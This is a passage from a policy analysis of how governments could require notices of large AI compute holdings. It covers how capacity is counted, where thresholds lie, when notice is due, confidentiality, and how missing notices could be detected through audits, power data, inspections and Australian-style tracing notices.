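Australian brokers complained that several notices about one parcel of shares added noise. The same could happen with compute, but there would be far fewer companies to track. BIS expected its 2024 draft rule to apply to no more than 15 companies. Even if a lower threshold for cloud providers brought in several dozen more, an official with a spreadsheet could reconcile their notices, as long as the companies used the same names and units.

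## How should capacity be added up, and where should the threshold lie?

A company that rents compute can truthfully report three different figures for its capacity in the same year. It might have a contract for 8,000 H100 equivalents, never run more than 3,000 at once, and keep only 1,000 busy on average. If the threshold is 5,000, the company has to report under a rule that counts contracted capacity, but not under one that counts use. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which figure to count before they set the threshold. They also have to decide whether the threshold should rise over time, because the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025.

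### Contracted capacity, peak use and cumulative use

The four customers in the table do the same amount of work in a year.

| Customer | Contracted in advance (H100e) | Peak use (H100e) | Cumulative use (chip-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves 12,000 for 30 days | 12,000 | 12,000 | 360,000 |
| Reserves 1,000 for 360 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 360,000 |
| Rents 12,000 on demand for 30 days | None | 12,000 | 360,000 |
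| Reserves 8,000 for 360 days, uses 1,000 on average | 8,000 | 3,000 | 360,000 |

A simple formula converts this use into operations:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The total number of operations is the peak speed of each chip multiplied by utilization, running time in seconds and the number of chips. Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach while they work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, take this method from Heim and colleagues and include it in a plan for auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer. For 12,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilization, the total is 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 12,000, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A thousand H100s running for 360 days at the same utilization give the same result.

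A capacity threshold of 5,000 H100e covers the customer that reserves 12,000 chips but not the one that reserves 1,000. One argument for treating them differently is that the larger customer can finish a large model in a month, before officials have had much chance to ask about it, while the smaller one needs nearly a year. But if each customer puts all its computing into one model, both models exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

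Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a cloud provider to calculate how much computing a customer has used. The easier one is to take the chips assigned to the customer and the length of the rental from billing records, then assume a utilization. The provider can also measure the work using counters built into the chips, the flow of data to and from memory, or power consumption, which isn't proportional to the work done. This is harder, and even exact measurements give only an upper limit on the computing used for a particular model, because some of the operations may have been unrelated to it.

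Billing records can also mislead. The customer that reserves 8,000 chips pays for 2.88 million chip-days, most of them idle. A provider that counted all those chip-days as active and assumed 40% utilization would report 9.8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the true figure. Even when only active chips are counted, the assumed utilization can put a customer on either side of the European threshold, since 360,000 chip-days come to 0.9 × 10^25 operations at 30% and 1.5 × 10^25 at 50%.

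Specialists' figures can be hard to reproduce for the same reason. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. If each chip's peak rate is 989 trillion operations a second, that many chips would do nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough. A rule could avoid most of these arguments by stating its cumulative threshold in H100e-days, which a provider can calculate without estimating utilization.

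Contracted capacity is probably the best main test for a notice regime. The number is in a contract both parties have signed, they know it before any work starts, and the customer can't exceed it without a new agreement. But this test misses customers who rent on demand, who can use 12,000 chips without reserving any. A second test based on cumulative use would cover them. It should apply to any 12-month period, because a 30-day run starting on 17 December would otherwise be split evenly between two calendar years.

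Peak use is less helpful because nobody knows it until afterwards, and the figure depends on how long a peak has to last to count. A company that borrowed 6,000 chips for an hour to test its software would cross a 5,000-chip threshold on an hourly measure but not on a weekly average.

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the rate of computing and the total. A customer that splits a training run between two providers might stay below a limit on total operations at each but still compute fast enough to attract attention. The two figures are also useful for checking compliance with different rules. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total operations twice a year. Two months after their paper appeared, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit on capacity instead. A customer using 758 H100s for six months and one using 10,000 for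 two weeks both use about 140,000 chip-days, so twice-yearly totals couldn't show which of them had exceeded the limit.

### Existing and proposed thresholds

The lowest threshold in the literature is 16 H100e, from the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would allow sets of chips above that size only in monitored facilities. The table shows this threshold and the other main ones on the same scale.

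| Source | Original terms | H100e | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | 16 | The chips must be in a monitored facility |
| European energy rule | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | About 344 | The operator files annual energy data |
| American rule, November 2026 | 12 million total processing performance (TPP) | 758 | Suppliers need a licence if the customer is restricted |
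| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips for multiple months | Roughly 2,000 to 10,000 | The use falls within the scope of treaty verification |
| American draft, 2024 | 10^20 operations a second | About 101,000, or half that in 8-bit operations | The company notifies the government |

The highest of these is over 6,000 times the lowest, mainly because they serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. These limits are cautious because nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a dangerous model. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 18 days to reach the lower limit at 40% utilization and about five years to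 reach the higher one. A notice regime with a threshold of 16 would probably bring in many university departments and ordinary businesses, and officials would learn little from most of the forms.

The November 2026 threshold is meant to deny restricted companies a useful amount of computing, so its drafters did not need to consider how many large holders officials could track. Because the threshold is set in total processing performance (TPP), the number of chips needed to reach it falls with each generation, from about 2,400 Nvidia A100s to 300 GB200s.

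Baker and colleagues count chips and time because they want to oversee frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller projects. They warn that verification can expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Counting chips is convenient for a research paper but too loose for a law, because the same number of chips can represent very different amounts of computing power. Five thousand A100s are about 1,600 H100e, while 5,000 GB200s are about 12,650 H100e.

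The 2024 draft was meant to find the few companies with the largest clusters, but its cluster threshold didn't match its model threshold of 10^26 operations. About 32,500 H100s can perform that many operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, so a developer could train a reportable model on a cluster a third of the reportable size. The draft took its cluster threshold from the 2023 executive order. Heim and colleagues had already pointed out that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, though they thought it would still help the government identify the companies that mattered.

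For a notice regime, it makes more sense to choose a training run that officials would want to know about and work backwards. Suppose they want to hear from anyone who could do 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, on a single model within a given time. At 40% utilization, the numbers are:

- 32,500 H100e for 90 days
- 16,300 H100e for 180 days
- 8,000 H100e for a year

A threshold of 8,000 H100e would therefore cover everyone who could train such a model within a year, and the number of notices from developers and other users would be manageable. Outside the five largest developers, about 10 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. That is enough for at most 1,250 holdings of 8,000, and the real number must be far lower because many of the chips are in much larger or smaller holdings. With a threshold of 100,000, the maximum would be 100.

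### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

When a company issues more shares, an investor needs more of them to reach a 5% disclosure threshold, and the company publishes the new total. Compute has no comparable total from which to calculate a percentage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fixed threshold of 100,000 H100e would have equalled OpenAI's entire capacity at the start of that period but only 6% of it at the end.

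The table compares three ways to set a threshold. The percentages are illustrative, chosen so that the relative threshold is also 100,000 at the end of 2025. World totals count chips sold. Epoch AI estimates the latest total at 20 million H100e, and its growth rates imply about 6.7 million a year earlier and very roughly 2 million the year before that. The last row uses the growth Epoch AI expected for 2026, about fourfold for OpenAI and threefold for the world.

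| End of year | OpenAI | World | Fixed | Indexed: 10% of OpenAI's capacity | Relative: 0.5% of the world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 2 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 6.7 million | 100,000 | 40,000 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 20 million | 100,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, expected | 6.8 million | 60 million | 100,000 | 680,000 | 300,000 |

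A fixed threshold is easy to follow because a company always compares its holding with the same number. But more companies cross it each year, so officials eventually have to read notices from firms far from the frontier.

An index tied to the leading developer keeps the list short but has some odd results. A company with 400,000 H100e would have to report at the end of 2025 but not at the end of 2026, because OpenAI had expanded. The company's chips could still do as much as before, and as much as OpenAI's could at the end of 2024. It might not know that it could stop reporting, since developers don't have to publish their capacity.

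A threshold set as a share of the world stock rises more slowly than one tied to the frontier index, because the leading developers are expanding faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers with a fifth of the world's compute quadrupled their capacity every year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. The total is hard to agree on, however. Half a per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 100,000. If the rule counts only chips that are running, the threshold could be 80,000 or 60,000, depending on how long installation takes, so a company with 70,000 couldn't tell whether it had to report.

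Avellar and Grunewald suggest reassessing thresholds periodically or tying them to a known quantity, such as the compute produced each year. Their threshold is for checking whether customers' use of compute matches their stated business, but the idea would suit notices too. Annual production is easier to establish than the total stock, because a few chip designers account for most sales and nobody has to estimate how many old chips are still running. On the figures above, it was about 13 million H100e in 2025.

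Borrowing percentages from company law has a deeper problem. The influence of a vote depends on how many other votes there are, so if a company doubles its shares and an investor buys none of the new ones, the investor loses half its influence. But a developer with 10,000 H100e can train the same model this year as last, however many chips other people have bought. A relative threshold is therefore much more useful for finding out who dominates the industry than for finding out who could train a dangerous model.

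Better algorithms make this worse. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given number of operations to become more capable, possibly much more, as algorithms and data improve. Heim and colleagues want thresholds reviewed constantly for much the same reason. A government worried about capability might therefore need to lower its threshold over time, while one worried about paperwork would want to raise it. Pistillo and colleagues say any threshold on training compute needs a way to update it, but an automatic formula could easily move it in the wrong direction.

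A fixed threshold that officials review every year and can raise or lower seems the best of these options. They would need to publish each change well before it took effect, and should explain whether the change reflects the growth of the industry or a new view of what a given amount of computing can do.

Notices after the first need their own threshold. Australian shareholders traditionally reported again when their holding changed by one percentage point. If a developer quadrupled its capacity in a year, requiring an update for each 1% increase would produce about 140 notices, compared with about six for each 25% increase and two for each doubling. An update for each 25% increase looks reasonable, along with a notice when the holding falls below the initial threshold.

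### Which holdings to add together

A rule can tell companies to add up capacity across sites, affiliates, providers and countries, but different parties have the information for each.

| Capacity to add up | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| One customer's chips at several sites of one provider | The provider |
| Chips held by companies in the same group | The parent, or a provider that has checked its customers' ownership |
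| Chips rented from several providers | The customer, or a government that receives every provider's customer list |
| Chips in several countries | The customer or its parent |

Capacity is simplest to add up across sites, because a provider knows which machines it has assigned to each customer, and Heim and colleagues note that its network records show which of them can communicate. A notice should include every site and state which ones are linked, whereas the American rule of November 2026 adds up only linked sites. A customer running finished models can use separate sites almost as easily as linked ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could train frontier-scale models on hardware divided among sites that each fall below every proposed monitoring threshold, and recommends registration for any cluster that exceeds either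 the computing capacity or the memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s.

A parent should count all the capacity of any company it controls. If it counted only in proportion to its shares, a parent that owned 60% of a subsidiary with 100,000 H100e would report 60,000, even though it could probably decide how all 100,000 were used. If one subsidiary rents 50,000 H100e to another, the group still has only 50,000, so its notice should leave out the internal lease.

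To add up a customer's capacity across providers, officials need each provider to report the start and end dates of every reservation. If a customer rents 60,000 H100e from one cloud until 30 June and another 60,000 from a second cloud from 1 July, adding the largest figure in each cloud's annual report would give 120,000, but the customer never had more than 60,000 at once. Cumulative totals are easier because chip-days can be added together whichever month they fall in.

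Avellar and Grunewald think cumulative limits would probably need a system for cloud providers to share information, like the ones financial institutions use to spot fraud across separate networks. Providers would need such a system if they had to enforce a limit themselves, but a notice doesn't require one because the customer can add up its own contracts.

National rules are likely to leave gaps between countries. Suppose a group uses 60,000 H100e in the United States, 30,000 in Japan and 30,000 in Norway. If each country has a threshold of 100,000 and counts only the chips on its own territory, the group doesn't have to file in any of them. The country where the group has its headquarters could require a worldwide total. The American draft of 2024 didn't clearly do so, since read literally it left out subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Other countries could require the same total from any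 company that uses a substantial amount of compute within their borders. All three governments might then receive a notice reporting 120,000 H100e, so each notice would have to break the total down by country to keep them from counting the same chips three times.

### When notice is due

Shares change hands within days, so disclosure rules for them set deadlines of a few days. A large compute contract can be signed a year or more before the computing happens, so for compute, which event starts the disclosure period matters much more than how many days it lasts.

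Suppose a developer signs a contract on 1 January for 100,000 H100e in a data centre that is still waiting for its chips. The chips arrive on 1 July, installation takes three months, and the developer starts a training run on 1 October. At 40% utilization, the run reaches 10^26 operations on 30 October. The table assumes that notice is due ten days after each event.

| Event | Notice due | Timing relative to the training run |
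|---|---|---|
| Signing | 11 January | 263 days before it starts |
| Delivery | 11 July | 82 days before it starts |
| First use | 11 October | 10 days after it starts, 19 days before it reaches 10^26 |

Signing gives by far the most warning. The 2024 draft could have given nearly as much, because its quarterly notices covered plans for the next six months. If the cloud company counted delivery as acquiring the cluster, its 15 January notice would have included chips due on 1 July.

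But a contract can cover more capacity than the customer will soon have. Epoch AI notes that capacity from the agreements Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 will arrive over several years. Construction can also run late. A notice filed at signing should therefore include a schedule of the capacity expected each quarter, listed separately from what the customer can already use. The customer should correct the schedule if it changes substantially.

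Delivery is a poor trigger for a renter's notice because the chips go to somebody else. The renter may not know when they arrived, so only the owner or operator could reliably report it. Delivery also gives less warning than it used to. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to earning revenue, but according to Epoch AI that had fallen to "within weeks" by late 2025. If installation in the example took three weeks, a notice of delivery would be due only 11 days before the training run.

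First use is the most accurate trigger because the chips are available by then, but it is nearly useless for early warning. The rule would also have to define "first use", because a cloud company may test a cluster for weeks before handing it over, and large clusters often open in stages.

Customers can start using chips almost immediately after signing if the chips are already running, as they were when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. A customer could sign on Monday and start training on Thursday, a week before its notice was due. To prevent this, a rule could require notice within ten days of signing or two weeks before first use, whichever comes first. The government still couldn't refuse permission, but a customer in a hurry would have to wait, a serious drawback when capacity is scarce. On-demand customers couldn't comply without giving up the main advantage of renting by the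 hour. They could instead report as soon as they crossed the cumulative threshold, though much of the work would be done by then.

Under any of these triggers, officials would be warned of only the first training run on new capacity. Once a developer has reported 100,000 H100e, it can start another run without changing its holding. For later runs, officials would need a separate notice about the training, like the one the European Union requires when a developer knows that a model will reach 10^25 operations.

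## Who should see the notices, and how would a missing or false one be found?

Companies should probably file full notices confidentially with a government, which would publish each large holder's total. Outsiders could check the totals, while site addresses and customer lists stayed private. Officials would find most missing or false notices by comparing them with other companies' records, such as a cloud provider's bills or a chipmaker's sales. A mismatch alone wouldn't prove that a notice was missing or false, so officials would also need the power to demand an explanation. Australian securities law has tools for this.

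### Public, confidential or both

Shareholding notices are public because they exist to inform other investors, who can lose money if a notice is missing or false. According to ASIC, a holder who breaks the rules commits an offence and may have to compensate investors who lost money as a result. A false compute notice has no obvious victim who could sue, so enforcement would fall to the government.

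The best argument for publishing compute notices is that outsiders would catch mistakes. Analysts already follow the construction, spending and power supply of the big AI companies, and they would notice a figure that didn't fit. The notices would also improve analysts' estimates. Epoch AI, for example, had overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by about 1.1 million before Amazon disclosed its volumes. Publication would also show whether the government was collecting the notices. Months after its mandatory survey of January 2024, BIS told the public only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

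Companies have good reasons to object to full publication. Rivals could use a schedule of future capacity to estimate when a developer can train its next model, and suppliers could use it to judge how badly the developer needs chips. Competing cloud providers could use a customer list to find sales prospects. A public table of addresses and chip counts would also help thieves and saboteurs choose targets, though this matters less for the largest campuses, whose owners have often announced them.

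OpenAI publishes its power figures, while Anthropic's prospectus initially omitted the total of its computing commitments. In Malaysia, most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. The analyst Royce Tan told The Star, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the authorities should be able to identify affected facilities "without exposing commercially sensitive information".

The American proposal of 2024 relied entirely on confidential filing. In the text listed by AGORA, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It had good reason to ask, because one office would have had details of every leading American developer's training plans and security measures, which foreign spies would have wanted. Confidential filing lets officials ask for much more detail, but outsiders cannot tell whether the officials have read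 the answers.

When BIS consults on its own rules, anyone whose comments contain business secrets sends a confidential version and a public one. A compute notice could work the same way.

| Public | Confidential |
|---|---|
| The holder's ultimate parent | Names of suppliers and customers |
| Total capacity it can use, rounded | Chip models and numbers at each site |
| Total capacity it operates for others, rounded | Site addresses and which sites are linked |
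| The date the figures describe | Capacity expected in future quarters |

The government could publish the totals six months late to protect companies' plans. That would still be faster than current outside estimates of developers' capacity, which took nine months to appear for December 2025. But leaving out a name doesn't always hide it. Analysts easily worked out that Microsoft was almost certainly the customer behind 72% of CoreWeave's revenue. In a country with one large cluster, a national total would reveal that cluster's approximate size, so officials might have to withhold it.

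### What reporting would cost

BIS expected its 2024 rule to take each company about 333 hours a year if 15 companies had to report. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 per company. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, so a year of reporting would cost about as much as two and a half minutes of that agreement. The estimate of 333 hours is a forecast, and nobody has been able to compare it with actual reporting time because the rule never took effect.

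The burden would be heavier for small cloud companies, particularly if they had to list customers well below the main threshold. Beyond the hours of paperwork, operators may have to renegotiate confidentiality clauses. Tan thought the new regulations could also delay some Malaysian projects, though he didn't expect them to change long-term demand. Data centres made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so even short delays could be expensive there.

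### Comparing notices with other records

No single record covers everything. The table shows what officials could learn from each and where they would have to get it.

| Record | What it can detect | What it misses | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and customer notices | A contract that one side left out or reported differently | A contract that neither side reported | The government |
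| Chip sales and shipments | Chips that no operator has declared | Who rents the chips, and whether they are still in use | Chipmakers, server builders, distributors, customs offices |
| Billing and allocation logs | How many chips each customer had, and for how long | Companies' own chips, and capacity from other providers | Each cloud provider |
| Electricity use | Claims too big for a site's power supply, and large unexplained loads | The number and type of chips | Utilities and site operators |
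| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings and sources of heat that nobody has declared | The chips inside, and who uses them | Satellite companies and governments |
| Inspections | Missing or undeclared machines at a known site | Sites that inspectors don't know about | Inspectors, after a visit |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Deliberate omissions | Anything that staff don't know or won't say | Employees and contractors |

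Matching notices takes the least work because the government already has them. In the earlier example, Lab L rents 110,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) from two clouds and has to report because the threshold is 100,000. If L files nothing but both clouds list it as a customer, an official can ask why. If L reports 25,000 H100e from Cloud B but Cloud B reports 40,000, the official can see which contract to ask for.

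Many mismatches will be innocent. L might count capacity from the day it signed while Cloud B counts it from the day the machines started, or the two might convert chips into H100e differently. A letter and a short period for corrections would therefore be a sensible first step. The 2024 proposal gave companies 14 days to complete a deficient filing.

If neither side reports a contract, officials have to notice that the chips are unaccounted for. Suppose chipmakers' records show that a cloud company has bought 50,000 H100s, but it reports operating 30,000. The other 20,000 might be in a warehouse, in another country or in someone else's possession. Gaps like this will be common, because perhaps 20% to 40% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet. Comparing notices with the previous year's sales would remove many false alarms.

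Sales records are also harder to follow after the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world, and conclude that tracing every chip isn't feasible. They suggest following a random sample through its invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They also note that American export filings show cumulative shipments, so an inspector can't use them to determine what is on a site today. A chip register would fill that gap. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to set one up for large collections of hardware, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

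### Auditing what a cloud has provided

Cloud providers' internal records are the most informative of these sources. According to Ansari, providers already record the type of chips each customer uses, the hours, the network layout and the power draw, because they need this information to bill customers and detect fraud. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald proposed a "compute provisioning audit" to check these records.

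1. The cloud company collects its allocation logs and bills for the period and links each entry to a customer. It adds measurements of utilization or power if it has them.
2. It calculates how many operations each customer's chips performed.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the total chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals for each customer to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with the bills and usage records that support them.

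The third step can expose a missing customer. Suppose a cloud provider billed 9 million chip-days in six months, but the customers in its report account for only 7 million. The missing 2 million chip-days equal about 11,000 chips running for the whole period. An auditor can also check the total from outside the company's books. If the provider declared 60,000 chips, it can sell at most about 10.9 million chip-days in 181 days. If it billed more than that, it has more chips than it declared.

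Avellar and Grunewald designed the audit to enforce possible limits on how much computing foreign clouds could sell to certain customers. It measures cumulative operations, whereas a notice regime requires the number of chips a customer could use at once. The allocation logs contain both figures, so an auditor could check a capacity notice without asking the provider for much more.

They rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated company could get around it. This rating is their own untested judgement. They acknowledge that the method is relatively invasive and depends partly on trusting documents the audited company produces, so they would limit it to customers above a certain size in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

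The United States has no system for accrediting such auditors. Someone would have to create one or pay for more officials, and BIS struggles to carry out its existing checks. Half-yearly reports would also come too late for early warning, since a large cluster can finish a frontier training run in about a month. The audit is better suited to checking whether last year's notices were true, which still gives companies a reason to file honestly.

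### What electricity use can rule out

An electricity meter can't give a reliable count of chips. Suppose a site draws a steady 60 megawatts (MW). Between 35 and 55 MW reaches the computing equipment, depending on how much goes to cooling and other overheads. If all of that power runs H100s at full load, the site has between 24,000 and 37,500 of them. If it runs Nvidia's newer GB200s, the site has the equivalent of between 43,000 and 66,000 H100s. The site could have fewer AI chips than these estimates if ordinary servers use some of the power, or more if some chips are idle, because idle chips draw less.

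An electricity meter reading is much more useful for ruling out a claim than for confirming one. A site that can draw no more than 10 MW, including from its own generators, can run at most about 11,000 H100e at full load, even with GB200s and very efficient cooling. If an operator reports 50,000 H100e in full use there, either the notice is wrong or most of the chips are somewhere else.

Power data can also suggest that a declared holding is too small. If the operator of the 60 MW site declares only 5,000 H100s, those chips and their cooling would account for at most 12 MW. The other 48 MW would need an explanation. A large conventional cloud business in the same building might account for it, and an inspector could confirm that in an afternoon.

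Energy used over a period limits how much computing a site can have done. Training a model with 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed takes about 2.9 million H100e-days, or roughly 58 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on GB200s. Even at full 8-bit speed, which no real training run would achieve, the same chips would use about 12 GWh. A site that used 10 GWh in the relevant months therefore didn't train the model by itself on chips of that generation. Officials would need to update these figures as chips become more efficient.

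Detecting AI work from power use is less certain than these calculations. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods mistake other computing for AI training. Small projects are also hard to distinguish from other uses of electricity. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a third of the threshold at which European data centres must report their energy use.

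Satellite images help find sites that aren't on the list. A new building with a large substation and rows of cooling units deserves a letter if no operator has declared it, and Ansari notes that infrared images can pick up the heat of an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues class satellite imaging as a supplement because it is less robust than other methods. For example, Epoch AI knew the location and size of Amazon's data centres, but its chip count was still almost 80% too high.

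### Inspectors and insiders

An on-site inspector can settle questions that meters and photographs leave open. Avellar and Grunewald rate such inspections as highly effective. The operator would send its inventory and a map of the racks beforehand, and the inspector would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips.

The sample doesn't have to be large to find a serious discrepancy. If an operator has declared 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, checking 60 serial numbers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 50 are missing, the chance is about 26%. That is good enough for a notice regime, because 50 chips don't change who counts as a large holder.

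Inspectors also need to confirm that the machines work and that the people showing them round are who they claim to be. Avellar and Grunewald draw this lesson from a 2026 US indictment, in which prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling conspiracy that included deceiving inspectors.

Visits are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for unexplained mismatches. For sites abroad, the same paper suggests asking the owner to send particular chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Removing a few wouldn't disrupt the site much. In a study of 1,056 advanced GPUs, the operator was already replacing about 0.45% of them a year because of faults.

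Inspecting only declared sites has failed before. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine visits to facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. It later began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each country.

Employees can report missing or false notices. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Very large clusters need electricians, engineers, accountants and security guards, so many people could report a violation. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for workers at the AI companies covered by the 2024 rule. A notice regime should also open it to the staff of cloud companies, landlords and resellers,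 who may be the only people who know that a developer's chips are there.

### Making a holder name the customer

In Australia, the name on a share register often belongs to a nominee, a company that holds shares for somebody else. A tracing notice requires the nominee to disclose who that is. The listed company or the corporate regulator, ASIC, can issue one. A shareholder can also pay a fee and ask ASIC to issue one, and ASIC must agree unless the request is unreasonable, for example because it is vexatious.

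The notice can go to a registered shareholder, to a person named in an earlier answer, or to anyone the sender reasonably suspects of having an interest in the shares or giving instructions about them. A company's suspicion must be based at least partly on information already disclosed under the rules. ASIC has more freedom and can also question a suspected holder's associates.

The recipient has two business days to describe its own interest. If the notice specifies particular shares, the recipient must also name anyone else it knows to have an interest in them, and anyone who has given it instructions about them. When ASIC acts on its own initiative, it can also ask about derivatives and associates, and the recipient normally has to supply the agreements behind the holding. Recipients don't have to research arrangements they have no connection with. But ASIC rarely grants exemptions, and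 generally doesn't accept that two days was too short.

The listed company enters the answers in a register within another two business days. Academics, journalists and the company's shareholders can inspect it for free, and anyone else can pay to see it. ASIC generally keeps confidential any information that only it can demand, through its own wider notices, so Australia also divides disclosure between the public and the regulator.

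The same procedure would work for rented compute, because each company in a chain usually knows the next one. Suppose an official learns of a 10 MW hall in a data centre, enough for about 6,900 H100s, and nobody has declared any chips there. The landlord names its tenant, a leasing company. The leasing company names a cloud reseller, and the reseller names a developer. If each company had two business days to answer, the official would have the developer's name within six.

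For this to work, the law would have to reach every company in the chain, including those too small to file a notice of their own. It would also have to override confidentiality clauses, since otherwise a Malaysian operator might have to choose between breaking the law and breaking its contract. The most useful question would be who gives the instructions, because the answer would identify whoever decides what the chips run, just as in share law it identifies the person who tells a nominee how to vote. Officials should also ask how many chips the customer has, how long it has had them, and who its ultimate parent is.

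Only the government should be able to send these notices. A listed company and its shareholders have a legitimate interest in knowing who owns it, but a developer's rivals have no similar claim to know who its suppliers are.

Some recipients may refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification regime can either presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. The second option seems fairer in domestic law, because officials could punish a company for not answering without assuming that it was hiding a cluster.

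### Freezing a holding

If ASIC considers that somebody has broken the disclosure or tracing rules, it can also use a freezing order, which can stop a holder from disposing of its shares. Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Financial Systems and Other Measures) Bill 2025* (2025) widened ASIC's enforcement powers along with the disclosure rules, and ASIC's guide explains how it will use these orders. ASIC has to believe that an order would help to protect people affected by the violation, deny the holder any benefit from it, encourage the holder to put it right, or preserve ASIC's ability to investigate and seek a remedy in court.

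While it considers a full order, ASIC can make an interim one, lasting up to 21 days, without hearing the holder first. ASIC must also consider any harm a full order would do to people who weren't involved. For example, if an investor broke the rules through a derivative, ASIC may freeze the derivative but leave the bank free to sell the shares it bought as a hedge.

Freezing compute would do much more damage than freezing shares. An investor still has the shares when the order ends, but nobody can recover unused chip time. A 21-day suspension of the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would waste about $860 million at the agreed price. It could also interrupt service for businesses that use Anthropic's models and have nothing to do with the notice.

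A law on compute should therefore give officials a choice of orders, from mild to severe:

- keep all contracts, bills and usage logs
- leave the chips where they are
- add no new capacity until the notice is correct
- stop using some or all of the capacity

Preserving records costs almost nothing and protects the investigation, so officials could order it without a hearing. A ban on new capacity would put strong pressure on a developer that is trying to quadruple its compute every year, without interrupting service to its existing customers. Suspending access is hard to justify for a late or inaccurate form alone, although a cloud company could do so quickly because it controls its customers' access.

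Officials should also limit the order to the party at fault. If Lab L has filed a false notice, they can restrict L's contract with Cloud A without affecting Cloud A's other customers.

### Reaching a cloud in another country

ASIC's freezing orders can affect foreign companies because the shares are listed in Australia. A government lacks that power over chips in another country, so it has leverage over a foreign cloud provider only if the provider wants something from it.

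The United States has the strongest position because cloud providers want American chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that American export law also applies to foreign resellers, and that BIS can impose civil penalties on them on its own. But they think tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical unless the two governments have agreed on access to records and, if necessary, sites.

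Conditions are easier to set before the chips are sold. A January 2026 licensing rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if, among other things, the final recipient runs rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A similar condition could require a foreign cloud to answer tracing notices about its large customers. It would be most effective with clouds that expect to buy more chips, and much less effective with those that already have all they need.

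Most governments don't control the supply of chips, but they could make cooperation a condition of selling cloud services to their residents, or get the information from the developer. If Lab L is headquartered in the country, the government can require it to list the chips it rents abroad and to produce the contracts and bills. The government wouldn't need the foreign cloud's help, but it also wouldn't have the independent record that makes a false notice easy to spot.

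Governments could restore that check by exchanging notices. Countries with similar compute rules could accept one another's notices, as Australia does with some foreign shareholding notices, so that cloud providers would not have to file the same figures several times. Tracing notices would need a further agreement, under which one country's regulator would question its own cloud providers at another's request and could lawfully share their confidential answers.
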